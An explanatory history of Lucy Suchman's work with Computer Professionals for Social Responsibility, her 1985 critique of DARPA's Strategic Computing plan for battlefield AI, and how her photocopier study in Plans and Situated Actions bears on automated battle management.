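# Lucy Suchman, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the critique of military AI

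## What was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and what did Lucy Suchman do in it?

Lucy Suchman is an American anthropologist who studies how people work with machines and has argued since the early 1980s against letting computers make decisions in war. Her *Curriculum Vitae (abbreviated)* dates her time at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing laboratory in California, from 1979 to 2000. She arrived as a research intern, finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984, and was head of a research group on work and technology when she left to become a professor at Lancaster University in England. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) came out of a study of people using a photocopier. While at PARC she also helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership organisation that began in 1981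 out of alarm about nuclear war and dissolved in 2013.

In *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions*, Suchman (2000) told an interviewer that she had been a student at Berkeley from 1968, was preoccupied like her classmates with the major American institutions, and wanted to write her dissertation on everyday life inside a corporation. A professor put her in touch with an anthropologist already working at PARC. There, the computer scientists' questions distracted her from her plan, and she did her doctoral research alongside a group that built expert systems. An expert system draws conclusions by applying many hand-written rules, which its builders collect from human specialists. In a medical system, a rule might link a set of symptoms to a likely infection. Expert systems were the leading form of AI at the time, and the Pentagon would soon propose to use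 them in battle.

The military funded most American computer science at the time, which made PARC an unusual place to work. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that computer scientists knew PARC as a place where they could work without pressure to apply for money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper is a history of CPSR based on its archives and on interviews with seven of its leading figures. However, in *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021), Suchman recalled that PARC researchers did have some government contracts, particularly with DARPA.

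### From a mailing list to an organisation

By 1981 the Cold War had turned tense again and Ronald Reagan had just become president. People who built computers had an added reason to fear nuclear war, because the United States relied on computers to detect a Soviet missile attack. A missile would take only about half an hour to arrive, so leaders would have minutes to judge whether a warning was real. If they followed a policy of launch on warning, which meant firing before the enemy's warheads landed, a false alarm could start a war. CPSR warned in an early newspaper advertisement that a computer failure, a human error or the two together could set off a nuclear war by accident.

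Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer at PARC, started the conversation. He had worked on military computing himself, first on SAGE, the computerised American air defence system, and later on the ARPANET, the DARPA network that preceded the internet. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2016), he recalled sending a message around PARC's internal network saying he was worried about nuclear war and asking what his colleagues thought. This took some nerve, he said, because nobody there discussed politics at work. Some colleagues told him he had no business raising it, and others thought the country had to be strong. Those who shared his worry began to talk, and Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* dates their discussion group to October 1981.

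Researchers and graduate students from nearby Stanford joined in, among them the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had belonged to an earlier anti-war group called Computer People for Peace. Winograd later wrote in CPSR's newsletter about DARPA's plans and military funding, and was president of CPSR by 1989. The group settled on its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. In early 1983 it registered as a non-profit, opened an office and began the newsletter. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, circulated a founding statement that members had argued over at length. In it they deplored the use of their skills to build weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". Ornstein, who retired from PARC around this time, had planned to move to Europe with his partner Laura Gould. He said they stayed because there was nobody else to keep the organisation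 running.

The founders modeled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who opposed nuclear war. They copied its way of combining professional standing with a moral position, and its structure of local chapters. Ornstein came to think the chapters may have been a mistake, because there are doctors everywhere, while computer researchers clustered around Boston and the San Francisco Bay. As a non-profit, CPSR had to do mainly educational work, and its guidelines ruled out lobbying for specific legislation.

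The new organisation soon targeted two government programmes. Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, in March 1983. It had its own office, aimed to develop automatic defences against Soviet nuclear missiles, and cost $22 billion over eight years. DARPA launched Strategic Computing the same year, a programme of about $1 billion over a decade to advance AI and computing. Its first military applications were a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle management system for a naval carrier group.

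Both programmes began after CPSR did, though later accounts sometimes confuse the order. Doug Schuler, a long-time member, wrote in the Public Sphere Project's notice of the group's dissolution, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, that CPSR formed in 1981 to question Strategic Computing, but that programme did not yet exist. Suchman's recollection fits the dates better. She told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that CPSR initially focused on the automation of command and control over nuclear weapons.

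### Suchman's part

Suchman was a founding member of CPSR and sat on its board for most of the 1980s. Her curriculum vitae and Lancaster University's page *Professor Lucy Suchman* both give the years as 1982 to 1990, while another account gives 1983 to 1991. CPSR was a group before it became a legal entity, which may explain the different starting years.

She also directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. In the early years, that chapter set the organisation's national agenda. In the first issue of the newsletter, in 1983, she and Larson wrote that members could use chapter meetings to learn the history and politics of the arms race and to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members were to limit themselves to the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy. The following year, she wrote the organisation's best-known attack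 on Strategic Computing with Ornstein and Smith.

Her other main contribution was as programme chair of the first conference on participatory design, which CPSR hosted in 1990. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as a way of involving workers in the design of the systems they would have to use, and CPSR did much to establish it in the United States. The subject was close to Suchman's research. In one of her first projects at PARC, she sat with clerks in the accounting office, whose work the computer scientists considered routine and ready for automation. She found that the clerks constantly had to improvise and use judgement to produce files that looked as if someone had simply followed the procedure.

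### Wrong, or only unworkable?

Suchman often led the discussions in which members tried to decide whether to argue that automating war was wrong, or to leave morality aside in public and argue, as people who built computers for a living, that the systems would not work. Emails in the archive show that members were discussing this by July 1982, before the group had registered or either programme existed.

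Smith strongly favored the technical argument, especially explaining the limits of what computers can do, and with good reason. In 1982, a computer scientist who said nuclear war was immoral had no more claim to attention than a priest or a schoolteacher, but very few people could explain why a large program always contains errors that its programmers have not found. The technical argument could also unite members who disagreed about politics. CPSR never asked them to agree, and a political manifesto might have split the group.

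In the campaign against SDI, CPSR argued that the software would be too large and complicated for anyone to trust. Nobody could test it properly, because the only full test would be a nuclear attack. An enemy might also attack in a way the designers had not imagined. The system might therefore fail the one time it was needed, and no amount of care beforehand could give anyone good reason to believe it would work.

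This argument reached people whom a moral appeal would have missed. David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, sat on SDI's advisory panel and did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. He resigned in June 1985, writing that the programme could not reach its stated goals, and CPSR circulated his papers explaining why. Finn and DuPont think that CPSR stood out among anti-nuclear groups because its members questioned the reliability of the technology. They add that the members gained credibility by speaking against research money their own profession stood to gain.

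But when critics oppose a system because it is unreliable, its supporters can reply that engineers will make it more reliable. If engineers do, the objection weakens, and a critic who has made no other has little left to say. Someone who believes it is wrong to hand killing over to a machine would object just as much to a machine that did it well.

How much the objection weakens depends on the version. The claim that programmers in 1983 could not write such software reliably was bound to become outdated. The argument about testing holds up better, because faster computers and better programming tools do not let anyone rehearse a nuclear war, and a missile shield would still meet its first real attack unrehearsed. That argument is strongest for a system that may run only once in a lifetime. It is much weaker against a tool that an army uses every day, because successes and failures accumulate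 and anyone with access to the figures can count them.

Gary Chapman, a former Special Forces medic who became CPSR's first executive director, warned in the newsletter that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war will produce only more ..." His objection does not fit neatly on either side. In his view, the problem is what people do not understand about war, and a more dependable computer would only carry out their misunderstanding with fewer failures.

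CPSR never chose outright between technical and moral arguments. Its early documents typically start from the technical premise that these systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresees, and end with the moral conclusion that nobody should let them make decisions where failure would be a catastrophe. The arrangement that Suchman and Larson described, in which members discussed morality in meetings and talked about computers outside them, suited this approach well enough. Finn and DuPont record that Suchman led the discussions but not which kind of argument she preferred. In 2021 she told Hendrix that CPSR had argued "all of the reasons" why automating nuclear command was a bad idea, and she traced her own interest both to her criticism of AI and to having come of age during the Vietnam War. As an anthropologist, she would in any case have fit awkwardly into a strategy that relied entirely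 on the authority of computer engineers.

### What membership cost

Members ran some professional risk, but less at PARC than elsewhere. PARC's managers did not support the activism, but they did not threaten anyone over it, so Suchman and her colleagues there were fairly safe. Elsewhere, some members lost opportunities because the military funded so much of the field, and the National Computer Conference, a major event for the profession, refused CPSR a booth in 1983. Strategic Computing had wide support among computer scientists, including other researchers at PARC. Still, CPSR's members had secure, well-paid jobs, while companies in the same valley were firing workers who tried to organise unions in the chip factories. Finn and DuPont suggest that CPSR escaped direct retaliation partly because its members presented their activism as a moral choice by professionals and not as labour action.

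### Civil liberties and the end

CPSR grew quickly through the 1980s and peaked in 1988-89, with 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. As the Cold War ended and the Berlin Wall came down, the danger seemed less immediate, and Ornstein thought this was really what undid the organisation. Foundation grants had also dried up. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new group that campaigned for freedom online and had wealthy founders from the software business, rescued CPSR in 1990 with $275,000. This was the largest donation CPSR ever received, and it was tied to work on civil liberties online. CPSR had come to that subject almost by chance in the mid-1980s, when Chapman and Ornstein were looking for more varied articles for the newsletter. It had already had one notable success there using its old methods. Its members had criticised a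 planned upgrade of the FBI's national crime database, arguing that it threatened privacy and was so unreliable that it could flag the wrong people. After their 1988 report, the FBI dropped a proposal to use the database to track people's movements, including those of people who had not been charged with a crime.

The EFF's money shifted more of the work to lawyers and lobbyists in the Washington office, and several founders were unhappy about it. Before a leadership retreat in February 1991, Winograd wrote that the civil liberties arguments were legal and social, not technical, and that his professional knowledge had little to do with them. He suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein could not see how the members' expertise qualified them to speak on most of these questions. Their complaint followed from Smith's 1982 position, since if technical knowledge is what entitles computer professionals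 to a hearing, they should keep quiet where they have none.

In her comment for the same retreat, Suchman wrote that she had long felt people used the words "drift" and "development" alternately for the course CPSR had taken. Finn and DuPont read this as concern about the organisation's changing values. It probably was, but she did not say in that sentence which word she thought was right. A member in San Jose had already complained in 1983 of a drift away from the nuclear issue.

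The EFF's money had run out by 1993-94. In 1994 CPSR helped to launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which continued the privacy work under Marc Rotenberg, the head of CPSR's Washington office. CPSR carried on with a dwindling membership until Schuler announced its dissolution in May 2013. He noted that hundreds of other organisations now worked on its concerns, and that the questions about computers in war remained, especially now that cheap drones were everywhere. Suchman had returned to the subject by then. She told Gross that moving to Lancaster had let her go back to an early interest in anti-militarism, and in 2013 she and the roboticist Noel Sharkey published an article on autonomous killing machines.

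## Why did Suchman and two colleagues oppose DARPA's plan for AI in battle?

DARPA set out its case for military AI in *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983. It expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years. Much of the money would go to chips, computer designs and AI software, but DARPA organised the work around three machines, one for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself up to 50 kilometres across country on reconnaissance. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a cockpit program that took over routine chores and spotted faults early. The Navy would get a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and the ships that sail with it.

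The Navy's system came closest to doing a commander's thinking. It would first display a detailed picture of the battle area, including enemy and friendly forces, the weather and the strike plan. It would then generate hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking. Next it would produce possible courses of action, run each one through a very fast simulation, and compare the likely outcomes by how well they protected friendly forces, how much damage they did to the enemy and whether they fitted the rules of engagement. The commander would then choose a course of action. The system would write the operation plan, send it out, and check events against the simulation to see whether it was time to plan again. After each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules based on the results.

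DARPA itself said that no existing system directly helped commanders generate options or weigh uncertainty. It estimated that its planned system would need about 20,000 rules, when expert systems of the time averaged about 2,000. The system would also need a computer that could carry out 10 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional machines ran at 30 to 40 million, so DARPA was counting on roughly a three-hundredfold increase.

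To show why the military needed such machines, DARPA told a story from a recent war. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in groups of four aircraft that split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The solution was simple, but the troops could not program it themselves. Engineers at home had to recreate the problem, rewrite the software and fly it out, which took several days even as an emergency effort.

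DARPA blamed the radar's failure on inflexible software and concluded that military computers had to become more adaptive. It argued that people could change the rules of an expert system quickly, so the next surprise would be easier to handle. But the radar failed because an enemy did something its designers had not foreseen, and people worked out what had gone wrong. This also suggests that a more adaptive radar would still have weaknesses, and that an enemy would have every reason to look for them.

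### Lynn Conway's rewrite

The plan named no author, and Suchman knew one of the people who wrote it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces the plan to Robert Kahn, head of DARPA's computing office. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Kahn's draft had too much about computers and too little about what they would do for the military. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper gave the job to Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just arrived from PARC. She took a small team to a contractor's offices in Virginia, narrowed the plan and strengthened the military applications. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper wanted, but only if the document carried no names.

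Three years earlier, Conway had been a senior figure at PARC and Suchman a new research intern. They recorded conversations about a chip-design project Conway had just finished, producing a transcript of about 55 pages. In *A Sociotechnical Exchange, Redux*, Suchman (2021) recalls that Conway looked for simple mechanisms beneath complicated things, while she, as an anthropologist, was wary of machine metaphors and social engineering. They later lost touch and did not talk again until 2020. Suchman's essay never mentions Strategic Computing, so it is unclear whether they discussed the plan when Conway had rewritten it and Suchman was attacking it.

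### The argument

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Suchman published their critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They published another version in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in February 1985, and the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted it that spring.

They started from three trends in warfare. Weapons had become more powerful, so mistakes could do more damage. Planning had moved further in time and distance from the fighting, so commanders depended on large, indirect systems of communication. Events also moved faster, so a miscalculation could spread before anyone corrected it. Together, these trends had left two nations able to destroy each other in less than an hour.

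They then restated DARPA's reasoning in plain English. Faster battles push the military to rely on computers, but existing computers cannot handle the uncertainty, so the military has to rely on people. But people cannot handle the complexity without computers, so the military needs better ones. The last step is flawed because needing a machine does not show that anyone can build it. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman found no argument in the plan that computers could be trusted with such decisions. They added that military technology had helped create the problem, which made more of it an odd solution.

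The critics' quotation from the plan made this reasoning seem more absolute than it was. DARPA had written that leaders would keep using computers for routine tasks but would "often" have to rely solely on people when something unpredictable happened. The critics left out the routine tasks and the word "often". They also left out the radar story, which was DARPA's best evidence and could have supported their own case.

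The critics' central premise was that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond properly only to a limited range of situations. As evidence they pointed to the American missile warning system, which regularly raised false alarms. A moonrise and a flock of geese had each caused one. A failing chip had put stray numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming. An operator had once loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive, and the system treated the exercise as real. Staff dealt with most alarms routinely, but several had set off the early stages of a full alert. The critics wrote that disaster had been prevented by people with judgement and common sense, who had so far always had enough time to step in.

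Suchman and her colleagues did not think anyone could program common sense. When people give a friend directions to their house, they do not explain what to do about a fallen tree, an accident or a flat tyre. The friend will cope by using knowledge picked up over a lifetime, and nobody could say beforehand which piece of it will matter. A programmer who tries to write all of it down as rules will never finish, so a system built from rules may do something bizarre when something unexpected happens. This was a problem for DARPA's plan because DARPA's whole case for it was that war had become unpredictable.

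Suchman and her colleagues concluded that when a crisis leaves only minutes to decide, there may be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans". They called the danger a human political problem and described intelligent weapons as another futile attempt at a technological solution. They did not say what the political solution would be, which leaves a gap in their argument. Governments can take years to agree on arms control, and in the meantime someone or something still has to judge the next warning.

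The three opposed greater reliance on automated decisions in critical situations. They did not reject AI research, calling AI a new and important technology, and said they had no quarrel with military projects as such. But they read the plan in its most alarming sense. The commander, not the computer, chose the course of action in DARPA's battle management system, and none of the three machines was to control nuclear weapons. However, DARPA did expect "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in nuclear missile defence, and it said the technology behind battle management could support missile defence too. A commander with only minutes to spare would also have little basis for overruling the computer's top option.

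The critique took one example of overconfidence from a Senate hearing that the *Los Angeles Times* reported in April 1984. The hearing concerned space-based lasers that would have to hit Soviet missiles soon after launch. Officials admitted that this might leave the White House no time to decide, and that a computer might have to decide instead. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and provoked a real attack, and Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this answer had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

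The exchange is weaker evidence about Strategic Computing than it looks, because the senators were asking about SDI and Cooper was defending the president's policy in a hearing that had turned bad-tempered. Roland and Shiman report that he privately opposed SDI and doubted that its technologies would succeed in his lifetime.

### What became of the programme

Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at PARC, defended the programme in the same journal in July 1985. *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik 1985) describes it as ambitious and perhaps overscheduled, but "basically sound". This does not really contradict the critics, because a research programme may be worth paying for even if nobody should trust its products with a decision about nuclear war.

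Some of the Pentagon's own advisers were less confident than Stefik. A panel of its Defense Science Board endorsed DARPA's applications in December 1984, but two members dissented in part: Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computer, and Robert Everett, who had helped to develop the SAGE air defence system. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA supposed. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers.

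Of the three machines, the Navy's did best, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. DARPA installed a version at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data the headquarters received, but kept it isolated from real operations. Naval officers tried it out and told the developers what to change. By 1987 it could finish some tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours, and its first expert system went into use to help monitor ships in the Pacific.

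The pilot's associate never reached a standard cockpit. In a 1988 demonstration, it took 180 minutes to compute a 30-minute simulated flight. Faster computers could fix the delay, but its separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and it could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres. The self-driving vehicle was one of the programme's biggest disappointments, at least in the short run, and the Army had seen no urgent need for it.

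Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, concludes that the programme made real progress in speech and language but never produced the general-purpose AI it sought. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, saw that expert systems built for one setting were hard to use in another. This supports the critics' point about the limited range of such systems. However, *Computer technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Roland and Shiman's history, warns that calling the programme a failure would be misleading.

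DARPA's best-known success in military planning came a few years later. DART, a program for scheduling transport, helped American planners move troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA said the program had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. DART showed that AI could be useful to an army at a time when many people doubted it. But a logistics planner has time to check and correct a schedule, as did the officers at Pearl Harbor. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were worried about decisions that nobody would have time to check.

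David Parnas's 1985 case against SDI was narrower than the one Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made against DARPA's plan. Like CPSR's, it rested on the impossibility of testing the software before a real attack, an objection that better AI does little to overcome. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also made claims about what computers could not do, and these have held up less well.

### The argument against today's AI

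In 1985 the three wrote that fully automatic translation "still eludes us" and that expert systems lacked the common sense of a small child. AI now translates between most major languages, and an ordinary chatbot can advise a driver who comes across a fallen tree or gets a flat tyre. The critics were probably right that nobody could write common sense down as rules, but they did not foresee that a system could learn much of it by being trained on vast amounts of text.

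The claim that every computer system has a limited range is still true, but every person has a limited range too. This limit counts against automation only if machines fail more often than people do, or in ways that are harder to predict or catch, and that has to be measured.

Consistency is one thing to measure, since a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested this in a task fairly close to military work, using decades of satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed. Each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5, which did best, was right all three times on 193 questions, once or twice on 13, and never on the other 20. Some weaker models were far less consistent, and GPT-6 Luna was right only once or twice on 100 questions. Asking again might expose an unstable answer, but it is less likely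 to help when the model keeps getting the question wrong.

The test did not include an enemy. In the radar story, the attackers had the same equipment and exploited a weakness in it, and a commander facing a capable opponent should expect the same. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred on ordinary questions may make many more if someone chooses the questions to defeat it. People can be fooled too, and a machine might now do better than a tired officer with four minutes to decide. The critics' only answer to that comparison was that nobody should be in that position. That is a good reason to want more time, but it does not settle who should decide when there is none.

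### Who decides what researchers work on

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also objected to how DARPA planned to direct research. DARPA proposed to tie funding closely to military needs, hold researchers to strict timetables and choose projects that would pull the technology towards military uses. The critics contrasted this with letting researchers follow their own course, but did not develop the point.

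DARPA was changing how it funded AI research. The military had paid for most of this research since around 1960, but *Computing, research, and war* finds that it did not link the research to specific products until the 1980s. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) gives Project MAC at MIT as an example of the earlier funding, which came with fewer conditions. The project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

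Inside DARPA, Kahn and Cooper disagreed about the same thing. Kahn wanted to fund good computer science and see what uses emerged, while Cooper wanted to name the uses first, partly because he doubted that Congress would pay for anything vaguer. Conway's rewrite took Cooper's approach. But in practice DARPA steered the research less than the plan implied. The Good Science Project notes that the managers of the basic research kept control of their projects, and that the team building the pilot's associate could not redirect them.

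Suchman took up the complaint again four decades later, as the third author of a study of how the Pentagon funds universities. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) began with 46,175 calls for proposals from a US government database. They kept only Department of Defense PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search these, sort passages by topic and find programmes that recurred from year to year. Then they read a selection closely, including three long-running programmes labelled as basic research and a group of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield.

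Basic research is supposed to be done without a particular application in mind, and some academics accept military money for it for that reason. But the military's funding calls often specify applications. One fellowship offered money for "blue sky" research and immediately added that the work must relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested that it could help aim artillery. The authors argue that the label "basic research" lets researchers avoid thinking about what their work is for, while the calls reward them for thinking like the military.

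They also found a pattern of argument that they call "one small problem". A call praises a technique, says that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers funding to fix this. For example, a 2021 call praised the success of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at chess and Go, but said it was unclear whether it would work on practical problems. DARPA's 1983 plan follows much the same pattern, with the radar's inflexibility as the small problem. Research normally proceeds this way too, and sometimes the problem really is small. The pattern is more troubling when officials treat the technology as inevitable before anyone has solved the problem. A 2018 call described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. In 2021, another call predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cybersecurity tasks within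 ten years, but said that deep learning came with few guarantees about its behavior.

The study is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but much weaker evidence of what researchers did with the money, because the authors did not examine the grants that followed. They also did not compare these calls with those of civilian agencies, which favour work that suits their aims too. They found that researchers also influenced the Pentagon, since new techniques tended to appear in its calls shortly after becoming popular in universities. They therefore describe researchers and the military as enlisting each other, whereas in the 1985 critique DARPA gave the directions and researchers lost their freedom to choose.

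## Does "Plans and Situated Actions" count against automated battle management?

While Suchman was criticising DARPA's plan, she was finishing a doctoral thesis about people using a photocopier. In it, she examined how a plan relates to what people do when they carry it out, which matters for any machine that has to infer what people are trying to do.

The thesis and the critique date from the same few years. Malone writes in *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* that Suchman and her colleague Austin Henderson filmed people using the copier in 1983. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, dates the thesis to 1984, the year the critique first appeared. PARC issued the thesis as a research report in February 1985, and the book followed in 1987. The critique therefore predates the book, but the two have a good deal in common. In the thesis, Suchman thanks Brian Cantwell Smith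 and Terry Winograd, both of CPSR, for discussions. The critique's example of a friend following directions could have come from the thesis.

### Plans as programs

In the early 1980s, most AI researchers thought of a plan as a set of instructions that produces action. On this view, a person has a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, quotes three psychologists who wrote in 1960 that a plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer". STRIPS, the program that controlled the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, used plans of this kind. Given a goal, it looked for an action that would achieve it, then for actions that would make that one possible, and so on back to the robot's starting point.

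On this view, people understand each other by watching what someone does and inferring the plan behind it, which AI researchers called plan recognition. One of them, James Allen, saw that this is hard because someone can turn on a light by flipping a switch, tightening the bulb or, in an old house, hitting the wall.

Suchman thought the planning model wrongly treated a description of action as its cause. Her best-known example, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1987), is a canoeist about to run some rapids. Above the falls, the canoeist may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then paddle hard to the right. Once in the current, the canoeist must respond to the water with whatever skill they have. The plan's purpose is to put the canoeist in the best position to use that skill.

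A plan is useful to a canoeist, who might hit the first rock without one, but Suchman claims that it does not determine what the canoeist does. She called action "situated" because people work it out in their particular circumstances, using plans as one resource among others. *Plans and Situated Actions* compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be looking at it.

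The canoe example is slightly misleading. Rapids are full of surprises, so a reader may conclude that situated action begins only when a plan goes wrong. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) calls this a common mistranslation of her argument. Even when everything goes to plan, the canoeist has to work out how "keep left" applies to a particular rock and current, which the plan does not specify.

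Suchman also didn't think a longer plan would help. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel once asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood by it. He kept asking for more precision and the job kept growing, until they told him it was impossible. Suchman concluded that each explanation the students wrote gave them something new to explain, and that they had not been copying out a list that already existed in the speakers' heads.

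### The photocopier

The study began after customers complained that a large new Xerox copier was too complicated. Xerox had advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat, who assured customers that they only had to press a green button. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the second edition of the book, Suchman recalls that she had one installed at PARC and filmed her co-workers, who were scientists and engineers, struggling to use it. She concluded that people had trouble because the machine was unfamiliar, whatever their technical skill.

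Her colleagues tried to solve the problem with AI. Richard Fikes, who had helped write STRIPS, designed an expert help system to coach users. It asked them about the job they wanted done, identified a goal from their answers, and selected a plan for that goal, which it presented a few steps at a time on a screen attached to the copier. The last instruction on each screen called for an action the copier could detect, such as pressing a button or taking paper out of a tray, and the next screen appeared once the copier detected it. The designers had assumed that anyone who pressed a certain button at a certain point was doing what the plan called for.

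Suchman filmed a second series of sessions with this system. The users, who ranged from eminent computer scientists to less technical people, worked in pairs. Neither member of a pair had used the machine before, so they had to talk the problem through, and she could hear what they thought was happening. She arranged the transcripts in four columns: what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what the machine showed the users, and the designers' reason for showing it. By comparing the first and last columns, she could find the exact point where the users' understanding and the design diverged.

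Making several two-sided copies of a bound document caused particular confusion. Users first had to copy each page onto a loose sheet, then feed the loose sheets through the machine. A pair would lay the first page on the glass, press the start button and get one single-sided sheet. They had asked for several copies, so they thought something had gone wrong and began to look for their mistake. According to the fourth column there was no mistake, because the plan called for one loose sheet and the screen was ready for the next page. But the users' worried conversation was all in the first column and none of it reached the machine, so no message appeared to confirm that one sheet was correct. A person standing beside them would have understood the problem as soon as one of them asked where the other copies were.

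Suchman called this a "false alarm", in which users see signs of an error they have not made. In a "garden path", they do make an error, but it happens to produce the signal that brings up the next screen as usual. The users assume all is well and carry on. The trouble may surface only several steps later, when it is hard to tell where it started.

The study was small, and Suchman describes it as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" into how people follow instructions, so it did not examine ordinary office work, let alone war. All the users were beginners working with one prototype, and the analysis does not measure how often each kind of trouble occurred. The set-up also favoured the human observer, because Suchman had arranged for the users to talk and could replay the tape. A human coach who watched one silent user once would have understood less. The transcripts show clearly how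 this machine misread its users, but they cannot show that every machine must do the same.

### From the copier to the battlefield

*Plans and Situated Actions* discusses a copier, a robot that pushed boxes, a program that coached children in arithmetic and a few similar systems. Its argument does not concern military systems, so using it against automated battle management requires an inference.

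Suchman made a related point much later in *Openings* (Suchman 2018), where she wrote that her early work on AI had alerted her to a problem with directives such as the laws of war, which presuppose the judgement people need to apply them but do not supply it. She also wrote that she had avoided any contact with military worlds until she moved to Lancaster. She probably meant as a researcher, since she had campaigned against military computing for most of the 1980s.

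DARPA's battle management system for the Navy was to rank hypotheses about what the enemy intended, so, like the copier, it would have had to infer plans from a few detectable traces. An aircraft that turns away may be retreating, short of fuel or leading its pursuers into a trap. The copier's users at least wanted the machine to understand them, whereas an enemy will supply false traces.

DARPA's design called for the system to monitor events and replan as the battle changed, rather than stick rigidly to its plan. Suchman had already described planners that did this. A program called PLANEX monitored the robot Shakey's progress by assuming that it had made each move as instructed and adding a margin of error every time. When the total error grew large enough, a camera checked where the robot was. Another planner, NOAH, asked its user whether each step was finished, and treated "yes" as proof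 that the user had understood the step and done it properly.

The stronger objection concerns what these systems could detect and how they classified it. A system replans when it detects that something is wrong, and on a garden path it detects nothing wrong. If decoys produce the signals of a retreat, the system can revise its plan every few seconds and still be wrong. Replanning can also produce the wrong response to a real problem. In Malone's example, a copier jams and then tells the user to reload all the pages in their original order, when the user knows that only the last one needs copying again.

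However, the comparison with the copier fails in one important respect. Suchman could tell what the copier had missed because she was watching the users. Officers in a command centre mostly see the same radar tracks and reports that go into the machine, so they miss most of what it misses. They can still ring the unit that sent a strange report, or wonder whether the enemy wants them to believe it. But in experiments Suchman cites, people trying to work out someone else's plan usually settled on one hypothesis, and explained away actions that did not fit before they would reconsider it. A system that kept several hypotheses open, as DARPA proposed, might do better.

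DARPA's other safeguard was that the commander would make the choice. Suchman describes another of Garfinkel's experiments that gives some reason to doubt how much this would help. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor gave random answers. The students found sensible advice in them, and when two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had learned more in between or had a deeper point. A commander under pressure could similarly see good sense in a poor ranking.

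### The reply from symbolic AI

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, published the main reply to Suchman in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1993. They defended the idea that thinking consists of processing symbols, patterns that stand for things in the world. They argued that this does not require following a fixed script, because a plan can be a strategy for choosing each action based on the latest information. A person or a program could therefore respond closely to circumstances while processing symbols.

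Vera and Simon applied this even to programs by AI researchers who had rejected the planning model, such as Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT. Suchman recalled that the two were already criticising the model on technical grounds and were delighted to get support from a different direction, so they were allies more than followers. They thought of a plan as something people communicate and then interpret as they go along. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It chose each move from what was happening on the board, without working out a sequence beforehand, and kept track of things by their part in the action, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Vera and Simon answered that "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol like any other.

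Suchman replied in the same issue that she had not denied that people plan. She argued that planning is itself something people do in particular circumstances, and that how a plan relates to the action that follows still needed explaining.

Vera and Simon were right that a symbolic program can respond to its circumstances, and Pengi is a good example whatever one calls its contents. This settles less about battle management than it seems to, because a strategy that depends on the latest information is only as good as that information. Pengi read the board directly from the game's data, without a camera or radar, so it did not have the copier's difficulty.

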